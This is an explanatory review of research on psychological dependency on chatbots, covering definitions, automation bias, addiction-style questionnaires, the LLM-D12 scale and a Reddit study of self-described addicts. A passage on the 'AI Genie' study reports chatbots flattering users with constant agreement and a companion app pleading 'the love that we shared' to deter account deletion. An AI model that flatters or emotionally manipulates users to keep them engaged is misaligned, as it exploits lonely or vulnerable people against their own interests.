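# Psychological Dependency on Large Language Models: How It Is Measured, How It Relates to Use, and Whether It Weakens Judgement

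## What reliance, dependency and addiction mean

Psychological dependency on large language models is the habit of relying on an AI system for decisions, work or company to the point of feeling less able, or less at ease, without it. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, and most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Research on this dependency is recent. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found 37 empirical studies, three from 2023 and 21 from 2025. They also found that researchers use "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" inconsistently. Some treat "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, others distinguish them by severity, and eight of the 37 studies contain no explicit definition.

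The choice between "reliance", "dependency" and "addiction" matters because people can use all three for the same behaviour. In an invented example, Dana works for a letting agency and opens a chatbot thirty or forty times a day. She uses it to draft letters to tenants, asks it which of two applicants looks safer, and in the evening tells it about a quarrel with her sister. When the service went down one afternoon, she put off a decision that she used to make in ten minutes and felt restless until the chatbot came back. Her manager would say that she relies on it, her sister that she depends on it, and her husband that she is addicted to it.

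The manager is right on the facts given so far. Reliance means using a model's output to do a task or reach a decision, and it is neither good nor bad in itself. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with autopilots and similar machinery, Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because using it takes more effort than it saves. Dana could also doubt the chatbot's letters and still send them because the workday is ending.

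Over-reliance means following a model where one's own judgement, or a check, would have given a better result. Dana over-relies if the chatbot gives her the wrong notice period and she posts the letter without looking up the rule. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include both accepting wrong output and delegating a decision that one ought to have kept. Detecting either requires knowing what the better result would have been. A notice period can be checked against the law, but there is no such benchmark for the quarrel with the sister, and Ibrahim and colleagues think that over-reliance in such matters is harder to detect and may have graver consequences. Even where a right answer exists, counting accepted errors is not enough. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language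 Models* (2026) points out that outcome measures alone cannot distinguish a user who relies on the model actively and for reasons from one who complies blindly.

Whether the sister is right depends on how Dana behaves over months, and particularly on how she copes without the chatbot. Dependency is habitual reliance in which a person feels less able or less at ease when the model is unavailable. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, make a similar distinction. They define reliance as functional trust that a system will do its job, and dependency as habitual or automatic use, often with less autonomy or less critical effort. How Dana felt on the afternoon of the outage is therefore better evidence than her forty daily visits. Her dependency is instrumental if she missed help with tasks and decisions, and relationship dependency if she missed someone to talk to. Neither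 kind implies that she makes mistakes. A person who cannot begin an email without a chatbot but checks every line is dependent without over-relying, and a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine once in his life and takes the wrong dose over-relies without being dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish dependency from over-reliance, and add that the two can reinforce each other.

Addiction, the husband's word, is a much stronger claim. A behavioural addiction is a loss of control over an activity that continues despite serious harm to the person's life. Dana would have to be unable to cut down, and her use would have to be doing real damage to her work, studies, health or relationships. Clinicians call this damage functional impairment and require it before they diagnose a disorder. One restless afternoon falls far short of these criteria. Li and colleagues, in a 2025 study that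 Dagnino and colleagues quote, accept that dependency may bring poor time management but say it "generally does not reach the severity associated with addiction".

Forty visits a day show that someone relies on a chatbot, but not whether they are dependent on it or addicted to it. An accountant may likewise spend all day in a spreadsheet without being either. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month, but cannot make any large decision until she has done so, is arguably more dependent than Dana. Dagnino and colleagues conclude that impairment, loss of control or distress distinguishes problematic use from ordinary use, and that habitual use or even attachment is not enough.

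### Why people hand tasks over

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define cognitive offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People decide whether to offload partly by how demanding the task is and partly by what they believe about their own abilities, and those beliefs can be wrong, according to the paper's main points as reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*.

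Experiments partly support this. According to research summarised in *Get the unbalance right*, offloading usually improves immediate performance, but people tend to offload more than they need to, and do so more if an experimenter has allowed it before. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes how people fall back on memory when a tool becomes slower or more awkward to use, and return to the tool when it becomes easy again. The same paper found that offloading improved performance but diminished memory. It is less clear how far these findings apply to chatbots, because a reminder gives back only what its owner put in, whereas a chatbot can give Dana a conclusion about two tenants that she never formed.

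A person also has to think the tool is worth the trouble. Perceived usefulness is how strongly someone believes a tool improves what they do. The idea comes from the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to predict whether office workers would take up new software. In the model, a program's features shape a person's beliefs about how useful it is and how easy it is to use. Ease of use also adds to perceived usefulness, because a worker who spends less effort on the program gets more done. These beliefs shape the person's attitude to using the program, which then shapes actual use.

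*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) tested questionnaires for the two beliefs in its title on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with self-reported current use, and perceived ease of use had a correlation of 0.45. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Davis treated more use as a success, whereas researchers on dependency treat perceived usefulness as a possible cause of a problem. The belief can also be mistaken. For example, Dana may feel that the chatbot improves her letters when it only makes them longer.

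### Where the question came from

Worry about over-reliance began with cockpits and control rooms. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system, which took the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit.

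Psychologists suspected that much misuse came from automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of looking and thinking for oneself. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow the aid even though it is wrong.

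Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same two effects in medicine, with correct computer advice cutting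 prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raising them by 86.6%.

Skitka's students followed the aid's errors even though they thought it was only about 81% reliable, when it was in fact 94%. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes similar behaviour in trained pilots. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in a simulator after a false fire warning, then said on a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough reason to do so. This difference between what people say and what they do matters for research on chatbots, most of which consists of questionnaires.

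Skitka did not study whether the students missed the aid once it was gone. That concern comes from research on addiction to computers, the internet, social media and smartphones, where researchers had been writing questionnaires about craving and loss of control for years. Many researchers later adapted these questionnaires for chatbots. Dagnino and colleagues trace chatbot scales back to a computer addiction scale of 2002, a social media scale of 2012 and a smartphone scale of 2013, and one study took seven of its questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. The field therefore draws on both laboratory studies of errors and surveys of how people feel, and a finding from one is not necessarily evidence against a finding from the other.

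### How researchers measure it

A **questionnaire scale** is a set of statements that people rate, with the ratings added into a score. Yankouskaya and colleagues tested one such scale, the LLM-D12, on 526 people in the UK. One of its statements is "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy." People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so six such statements give a score between 6 and 36, but adding up the ratings doesn't determine the score at which dependency begins.

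**Factor analysis** finds which answers rise and fall together. People who call the chatbot their go-to for decisions also tend to feel uneasy deciding without it, but neither answer predicts as well whether they treat it as a companion. The analysis would put the first two statements in one group, or factor, and the companion statement in another. A statement's "loading" measures how closely it tracks its factor. The go-to statement loads at 0.78, so it shares about 61% of its variation (0.78 squared) with the factor. Researchers choose the factor's name, so statements that all measured enthusiasm could still form a clear factor labelled "dependency".

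**Cronbach's alpha** expresses how consistently the statements in a scale hang together, normally on a range from 0 to 1, and researchers usually accept 0.70 or more. When all the statements vary equally, it depends only on their number, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The LLM-D12's six statements on tasks and decisions have an alpha of 0.84, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.47 between statements. Twelve statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.91. Adding more statements of the same sort can therefore raise alpha, and a high value does not prove that the scale measures the right thing.

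A **regression coefficient** is the difference in one quantity associated with a one-unit difference in another, with the other variables in the calculation held constant. Yankouskaya and colleagues had people rate how often they used their model from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 1.36 more points of instrumental dependency on a 6-to-36 scale, so two people five points apart in frequency would differ by nearly 7 points on average. Individual scores vary widely around that average, since frequency, place of use, device and input method together accounted for about 16% of the variation. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the use or the dependency came first.

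**Cohen's d** expresses the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread within them:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Skitka's experiment, the gap in missed events was 2.44 − 0.18 = 2.26 and the standard deviation, from the figures in her report, was about 1.51, so d was about 1.5. The same calculation for overall performance gives a d of about 0.5 in the aid's favour, so whether the aid "harmed" the students depends on the measure.

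The last distinction is between one-off surveys and panel studies. In a **one-off survey**, researchers question people once. If lonely people score higher on dependency, loneliness may have led to dependency, dependency may have led to loneliness, or something else, such as a bad year, may have led to both. Nearly all the studies that Dagnino and colleagues collected are one-off surveys. In a **panel study**, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether people who are lonely in March tend to become more dependent by September, or whether dependent people tend to become lonelier. This can show which came first, but a bad year may still have caused both.

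In a **randomised trial**, researchers decide by lot who gets the model. With enough people, the two groups then differ, on average, only in that respect, so a later gap between them is good evidence that access to the model caused it. But researchers can only assign access to a chatbot, or a number of minutes with it, not dependency itself, and a habit like Dana's may take longer to form than most trials last.

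Researchers disagree about whether dependency is an addiction, a new condition with its own forms, or heavy use under an alarming name. They also disagree about how it affects judgement, both while people have the model and after they lose access to it. Answering the first question does not answer the second, since Dana might be getting worse at choosing tenants without being anywhere near addicted.

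## The view that dependency is a behavioural addiction

People who call dependency on chatbots an addiction can point to gambling. A gambler takes no drug, yet a psychiatrist can diagnose him with an addiction if he keeps betting after it has cost him his savings. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, notes that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study. Neither manual includes a chatbot disorder. But if a person can become addicted to a game, it is hard to rule out addiction to a chatbot in principle, and some researchers think the first cases have already appeared.

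Their explanation starts with reinforcement, the process by which a welcome result makes a person repeat whatever produced it. A chatbot can provide positive reinforcement, such as praise or a good story. It can also provide negative reinforcement by temporarily relieving something unpleasant, such as loneliness. Vasiliu describes a proposal that four features of chatbots strengthen this process. Replies vary unpredictably, so the next one may always be better, and an almost satisfactory reply may work like a near miss on a slot machine. Replies also arrive at once, notifications prompt people to return, and the chatbot tends to agree with the user. The proposal attributes the effect to dopamine, but it comes from a literature review, and nobody tested it by measuring dopamine in chatbot users.

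### Turning gaming criteria into statements about chatbots

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria that research on chatbot addiction borrows. DSM-5 lists nine for internet gaming disorder: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, loss of other interests, continued use despite known problems, lying about the amount of play, playing to escape, and risking or losing a relationship, job or opportunity because of play. A person must meet at least five within 12 months. ICD-11 has three: impaired control, growing priority of gaming over the rest of life, and continuation despite harm. Chatbot researchers also use psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction, which overlap heavily with the DSM-5 list.

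Preoccupation, which Griffiths calls salience, means that an activity dominates someone's thoughts. A researcher could measure it by asking Dana to rate how often she plans her next chat while showing someone a flat. Withdrawal is the distress people feel when they can't do the activity. In *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, students rated the statement "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence." Tolerance means needing more and more of the activity to get the same effect. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* covers this with the statement "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more", where GAI means generative AI.

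Loss of control shows most clearly when people try to cut down and fail. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, adapted statements about failing to use a smartphone less into one about trying to use AI less and never succeeding for long. Conflict means the activity damages work, study or relationships, so Dana might rate how often she has missed a viewing because she was chatting. Mood change means using the activity to feel better. One of Wu and colleagues' draft statements for it was "Using AI to assist my studies makes me feel calm and relaxed."

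These statements are not equally strong evidence of a problem. A student who feels calm with a chatbot may be fine, but most people would say that a student who has tried several times to stop and couldn't has a problem. Wu and colleagues accept that a student can use AI intensively for a project without being dependent. In their view, loss of control begins when she keeps using it despite conflict with other duties, or when she can see that it no longer helps much. This distinction is a strength of the addiction view because it gives a reason to worry about some heavy users but not others.

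Vasiliu suggests a stricter provisional test with four features: loss of control, functional impairment, reliance on the chatbot to manage one's emotions, and continued use despite knowing the harm. Dana might meet the third. On the facts so far, she would not meet the others, because she has never tried to cut down and the outage delayed only one decision.

### The main scales

The table describes five of the scales built from these criteria. Its details come from Vasiliu and from studies that developed or adapted the scales, including *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026), *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), and *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*. PUCAI-6 stands for Problematic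 Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence, and AIDep-22 is the scale by Wu and colleagues. Text in quotation marks is the wording of a statement, and the other entries describe what the statements cover.

| Scale | Items | Factors | People tested | What people rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11, from 1 to 4 | One | 1,040 adults in Taiwan | Preoccupation, loss of control, impairment |
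| PUCAI-6 | 6, from 1 to 5 | One | 677 people, with items reworded for generative AI | "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8, from 1 to 7 | One | 200 students in Paraguay, in Spanish | "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable" |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11, from 1 to 5 | Three: cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences, withdrawal | 1,333 people in the US and Singapore | Persistent thoughts about AI, worse performance, distress without access |
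| AIDep-22 | 22, from 1 to 5 | Four: emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | Two samples of 400 students in China | "I would feel anxious and frustrated if I couldn't use AI for my studies" |

A sixth scale, the LLMs Dependence Scale, has 18 items and two factors, existential dependence and functional dependence. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, say its items cover cognitive and emotional reliance, loss of the ability to solve problems alone, and discomfort when the model is unavailable. The scale combines addiction theory with research on trust in computers. It treats dependence as a progression from useful help to harmful reliance, so frequent use alone does not count as dependence. Tran and colleagues were testing a Spanish version of a competing scale, the LLM-D12,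 but they accept that the addiction-based scales are well suited to detecting harmful overuse.

Goh (2025) developed the Generative AI Dependency Scale in a master's thesis, *Generative artificial intelligence dependency*, by testing the borrowed criteria instead of simply rewording them. According to Alkan and colleagues, development began with 30 items drawn from research on internet and smartphone addiction and took six studies with 1,333 participants, although Goh's thesis gives the total as 1,223. The final scale kept 11 of the items.

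The questionnaire doesn't measure tolerance, which in a drinker means needing four glasses to feel what two used to give him. Alkan and colleagues say it was left out because a person who uses a chatbot for four tasks instead of two may only have become more efficient with it. Mood regulation was also left out, because it overlapped too much with negative consequences. Scores on the final questionnaire were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.87 when people took it twice, a week apart. Alkan and colleagues then translated the scale into Turkish and found the same three factors among 640 people.

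Results for the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale are more mixed. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave it to 301 adults and found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which looks excellent, but the answers fitted a single factor poorly. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, was 0.178, and it should be no higher than about 0.08. Total scores also correlated at 0.517 with a five-item scale of AI dependence, so the two scales share about 27% of their variance, which is low for questionnaires that are supposed to measure nearly the same thing.

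The mean ratings for the 11 items in that study add up to about 17, on a range from 11 to 44, so the typical respondent disagreed with most of the statements. This is at least what one would expect of an addiction scale, because a scale on which everybody scored high would be measuring something else.

Defenders of the view can also point to how often the same symptoms turn up across studies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, drew on user interviews and earlier theories to produce 20 items on uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impacts. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* divides the problem into salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment. This agreement is less impressive because most of the researchers started from the same theories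 of addiction, and critics object that people who write items about addiction symptoms will naturally find them. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* adapted a 10-item smartphone scale for Chinese school students but explicitly did not assume that the two problems were equivalent.

### Users who call themselves addicted

Better evidence would come from people who describe the problem without being given a questionnaire. Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and kept 334 in which the writers described their own addictive use. Three researchers sorted these by type of use, symptoms, and the features that users blamed. In the University of British Columbia's statement *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the study's senior author, Dongwook Yoon,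 calls AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" and complains that some researchers deny it is real.

Some of the accounts seem to go beyond ordinary enthusiasm. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, had lost interest in old hobbies, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Another spent whole days entering prompts and reading about invented characters while schoolwork suffered. A third had repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account and still couldn't stop. Two people dreamt that they had relapsed. Shen and colleagues found at least one symptom in 197 of the 334 entries. Among those 197, salience was the most common (55.3%), followed by conflict with other parts of life (32.0%), difficulty managing emotions (23.9%), relapse (22.8%), withdrawal (19.3%) and mood modification (14.2%).

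Conflict is the most important symptom here because it comes closest to the functional impairment that clinicians require to diagnose addiction. It appears in 63 of the 334 entries, or about 19%. The true share may be higher, because nobody asked these people about each symptom, and a person who didn't mention trouble at work may still have had it. The study can't show how common the problem is, since no clinician examined anyone and people who post about being addicted are an unusual group. But it does make it hard to claim that no chatbot user loses control or suffers for it.

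Shen and colleagues distinguish three types of addiction. The largest, Escapist Roleplay, accounts for 125 entries by people who became absorbed in fictional worlds they built with a chatbot. Twenty-two of them already struggled with maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. In the 86 entries of the Pseudosocial Companion type, people became attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or relative, and often mentioned loneliness. The third type, Epistemic Rabbit Hole, covers only 13 entries. These users asked question after question and told themselves they were being productive. One found the thought of going back to Google unsettling. The remaining 110 entries have no clear type.

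Of the 224 entries with a type, 94% concern stories or companionship. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for addiction to chatbots as entertainment or company than as tools for work, which matters for someone like Dana, who uses her chatbot mainly for letters and tenants. Similarly, Vasiliu reports a survey of 364 users in which emotional attachment to the chatbot was associated with addiction scores, but functional attachment was not.

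In every type, according to Shen and colleagues, users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which the paper calls the "AI Genie" phenomenon. Roleplayers blamed customisation and being able to keep many conversations going at once, and people with companions blamed constant agreement and appeals to their feelings. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, for example, the company warns them that they will lose "the love that we shared". A few of the people who asked endless questions blamed the instant replies. All this is plausible, but it rests on users' own explanations. To find out whether agreeableness makes people use a chatbot compulsively, a researcher would have to give some users a less agreeable one.

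Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing ever more time. Instead, people opened more conversations or turned to the chatbot for more kinds of tasks and support. Shen and colleagues suggest that this broader use may be a form of tolerance. That seems too generous, because people also find new uses for tools they aren't addicted to. But use can still count as an addiction without tolerance. DSM-5 requires only five of its nine criteria for gaming disorder, and earlier researchers have found that tolerance is sometimes absent from gaming and internet addictions as well.

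The evidence on attempts to quit comes from very few entries. Users reported that simply stopping or cutting down was helpful in 13 of 28 entries and unhelpful in the other 15. Substitutes such as writing, drawing or a hobby worked better, particularly for roleplayers, and users found them helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Making real connections helped all four people in the companion group who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. If this pattern held in a larger study, a therapist would need to know what a patient gets from the chatbot before giving advice.

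Vasiliu describes one patient whom a psychiatrist did see, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no earlier addictions. He used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers based on an idol and spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and the psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and leave out romance, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. His impairment was real, but the remedy is odd for an addiction because he kept using the chatbot and changed only the relationship.

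### When a company takes the chatbot away

Withdrawal is difficult to study while people can open a chatbot at any time, but companies sometimes make it possible unintentionally by removing a feature. When the AI companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users on a Reddit forum reacted with grief, anger and distress, according to a study that Vasiliu summarises. Many had turned to Replika because of loneliness, trauma or unmet needs in their relationships, and had lost a way of coping. Vasiliu compares their reactions to withdrawal but adds that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition.

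OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

These episodes don't fit the addiction view neatly, because Replika's users still had Replika and ChatGPT's users had a newer model. A heavy drinker whose usual brand is out of stock buys another one. People who had GPT-5 and still wanted GPT-4o seem to have missed something particular about it, more as one misses a person, though some may just have preferred the way it wrote. A better test of withdrawal would be to take all chatbots away from heavy users for a week or two and record how they feel each day. Distress that rose and then faded would suggest withdrawal, while irritation that lasted only as long as they had work to do would suggest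 that they missed a good tool.

### Who scores high

If the scales measure something like an addiction, high scorers should resemble people with other behavioural addictions, who are more often depressed, anxious or lonely, and they mostly do. Dagnino and colleagues found that studies using addiction-type measures consistently link higher scores to depression, loneliness, social anxiety, escapism and low self-esteem, and that younger people and men are at greater risk. Goh found that people with higher scores on the Generative AI Dependency Scale were lonelier, procrastinated more and had more unmet basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others.

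The links are not very strong, however. In *Dark Tetrad traits*, problematic use correlated at 0.35 with intolerance of uncertainty (how badly a person copes with not knowing what will happen), which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Barrios and colleagues found that students in Paraguay who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for social and academic background. They found no significant link with depressive symptoms. With only 200 students, the study could easily have missed a weak effect, but it was less likely to miss a strong one.

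The direction of causation is also unclear. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, examine a model in which loneliness leads to problematic use through social anxiety and self-control. They questioned 400 students only once, so the order of these steps is an assumption.

A panel study described by Vasiliu provides better evidence. Researchers questioned 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, using five items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. Anxiety and depression were associated with later dependence on AI, but dependence was not associated with later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or seek company explained the association, while using it for fun or to get things done did not.

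Supporters of the addiction view can accept this result, since many people drink or gamble to escape bad feelings. But the chatbot use may instead be a poor way of coping with existing distress and not a disorder of its own, a reading that also fits the result and that Vasiliu takes seriously. A doctor treating a lonely, depressed student who can't stop talking to a chatbot will try to reduce the chatting if they see it as an addiction, but will begin with the depression if they see it as a way of coping.

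## The view that dependency takes two forms and need not be a disorder

Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that addiction is the wrong starting point for understanding dependency on LLMs. In their view, people can depend on a model for tasks and decisions or as a companion, and neither form has to be a disorder. For example, someone might return to a chatbot because it drafts a decent letter in a minute, or because it seems to understand her side of a quarrel. They argue that people return to LLMs mainly for useful results and a sense of being understood, whereas games and social media keep people coming back through novelty, feedback from others and fear of being left out. Returning to something that works is often sensible, so using criteria borrowed from gaming may lead researchers to treat a reasonable habit as an illness.

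The group came to this position in two steps. In the first, *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) still leaned towards addiction. They expected some users to show tolerance, conflict with the rest of life and something like withdrawal, although they used "addiction" loosely, to mean a tendency rather than a diagnosis. They left open whether the usual components of addiction adequately describe the problem. They had no new data and admitted that there was too little evidence for fears about addictive chatbots.

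The paper attributes dependency to four features of ChatGPT. The first is personal relevance. The chatbot takes trivial or embarrassing questions seriously, remembers earlier conversations and helps with many kinds of tasks, so users feel known and capable. The second is the pseudosocial bond, a one-sided relationship like a fan's with a celebrity, which takes less effort than a friendship and brings fewer disappointments. The third is productivity. A worker who finishes tasks quickly may take on more of them, and then be unable to keep up without the chatbot. The fourth is that handing over decisions saves thought but may leave a person less confident about the next decision. A driver whose satnav fails can go back to a map, but the paper suggests that ChatGPT is harder to replace because it does so many jobs and also offers reassurance.

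The firmer objection to addiction criteria came a few months later, with the LLM-D12. Tran and colleagues add the practical objection that most addiction-based scales rate everyone on a single range from mild to severe. Someone who uses a chatbot heavily to save time may get the same score as someone who uses it because they are lonely, even though they would need quite different help, if the first person needs any.

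This complaint is stronger than the argument about motives. People also play online games for company and for the pleasure of getting better at something, so the contrast with older technologies is not very sharp. A good reason for starting also doesn't rule out addiction. People take sleeping pills because they work, and some still lose control of their use. Likewise, a person who can't stop using a chatbot despite serious harm has a problem, however useful the chatbot is.

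### From 26 statements to 12

Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 statements to cover the four features: six on personal relevance, seven on the pseudosocial bond, six on productivity and seven on decisions. Respondents answer about the model they use most, and must lean towards agreeing or disagreeing because there is no neutral option. After 27 people tried out a draft, the researchers made some of the wording less confrontational.

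In March and April 2025, the researchers surveyed 646 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed incomplete and inattentive responses and a few from groups too small to analyse, which left 526 people. The average age was about 28 and the average rating for frequency of use was 8.5 out of 10, so the sample was mostly young people who used LLMs often.

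The researchers first checked each statement for monotonicity, meaning that people who are more dependent overall should be more likely to agree with it. To test "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making", for example, they would group people by their scores on the other statements and see whether agreement rises from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. A scalability coefficient measures how closely a statement's ranking of people matches the ranking from the rest of the scale, and researchers usually want at least 0.30. The researchers dropped seven statements that failed the check, with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.18.

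The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't fix in advance which statements belong together, on a random half of the sample (263 people). Neither two nor three factors fitted the remaining 19 statements well. The researchers removed three statements that were only weakly related to their factor and four that overlapped with others in ways the factors didn't explain. For the 12 statements left, they kept two factors because two fitted better than three (RMSEA of 0.078 versus 0.100, where lower is better).

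The figures for the choice between two and three factors are odd. Chi-square measures the total mismatch between a model and the data, and adding a factor should normally reduce it. The paper gives 73.1 for two factors and 92.1 for three, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. This matters a little because an earlier test had suggested three factors.

The researchers used the other 263 people's responses for a confirmatory analysis, which tests how well the data fit a grouping of statements into factors that is specified beforehand. The RMSEA was 0.076, just inside the usual limit. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the statements are unrelated, was 0.958. Researchers usually consider a CFI of at least 0.95 good.

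Splitting the sample is a sensible precaution, because a pattern that recurs in different people is less likely to be due to chance. The precaution may have been incomplete here, because the paper's methods section describes a first exploratory analysis on the whole sample, while its results section describes one on half of it. If responses from all 526 people were used to choose which statements to keep, the confirmatory analysis did not use entirely new data.

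All six relationship statements come from the original seven on the pseudosocial bond. Judging by the order in which the paper lists them, three of the instrumental statements are about decisions, two are about personal relevance and only one is about productivity. The researchers dropped a statement that the model "understands me well" and another that it improves one's work. The finished scale therefore barely covers the two things that, in their account, bring people back to the model, so it cannot test that explanation. The limited coverage need not be a flaw, since a cause of dependency doesn't have to be part of the dependency itself.

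### Scoring Dana

A researcher scores the questionnaire by adding up the answers, each from 1 to 6, for each subscale. Agreeing with the statement about using the model solely as a tool indicates less dependency, so the researcher first subtracts that answer from 7. The table shows invented answers for Dana alongside each statement's loading in the UK study.

| Statement, shortened | Loading | Dana's answer | Points |
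|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental dependency** | | | |
| Less confident deciding without it | 0.706 | Agree | 5 |
| Loses track of time while using it | 0.715 | Somewhat disagree | 3 |
| Feels more rewarded doing tasks with it | 0.569 | Somewhat agree | 4 |
| Turns to it even for decisions she could make alone | 0.718 | Agree | 5 |
| Goes to it first for help with decisions | 0.778 | Agree | 5 |
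| Uneasy deciding without it | 0.754 | Somewhat agree | 4 |
| **Relationship dependency** | | | |
| Shares details of her private life | 0.791 | Agree | 5 |
| Treats it as a genuine companion | 0.756 | Disagree | 2 |
| Feels less alone when she needs to talk | 0.941 | Somewhat disagree | 3 |
| Finds that it adds to her social life | 0.772 | Strongly disagree | 1 |
| Uses it solely as a tool (reversed) | 0.646 | Somewhat disagree | 7 − 3 = 4 |
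| Feels less alone, so less need to talk to others | 0.927 | Disagree | 2 |

Dana scores 26 for instrumental dependency and 17 for relationship dependency. Yankouskaya and colleagues also allow the scores to be added, which gives her a total of 43, but the total hides the difference between them that the scale is meant to show. The average answers in the UK sample add up to about 21 and 14, so she is above average on both, more clearly on instrumental dependency.

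Cronbach's alpha is 0.84 for the instrumental subscale and 0.91 for the relationship subscale. Two of the relationship statements inflate the second figure. Both contain the words "It helps me feel less alone", so anyone who agrees with one will almost certainly agree with the other, and they have by far the highest loadings.

### Whether there are really two forms

The case for two subscales rests on several tests, and the scale only just passes the first of them. Average variance extracted is the share of the variation in a group of statements that their factor accounts for. It equals the average of the squared loadings, which for instrumental dependency is:

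(0.706² + 0.715² + 0.569² + 0.718² + 0.778² + 0.754²) / 6 ≈ 0.504

A common rule is that this should be larger than the squared correlation between the two factors, which is 0.503, because a factor should have more in common with its own statements than with the other factor. Relationship dependency passes easily, at 0.659, but instrumental dependency passes by only 0.001. It would have failed if the statement about feeling rewarded had loaded at 0.56 instead of 0.569.

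The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) gives clearer support. It compares the average correlation between statements on different subscales with the average correlations within each subscale:

HTMT = r(between) / √(r(within instrumental) × r(within relationship))

A ratio near 1 would mean that dividing the statements into two groups was pointless, and researchers usually want a ratio below 0.85. The UK ratio was 0.589. The two alphas imply average correlations of about 0.47 and 0.63 within the subscales. Together with the ratio, they imply that an instrumental statement and a relationship statement correlate at about 0.32 on average.

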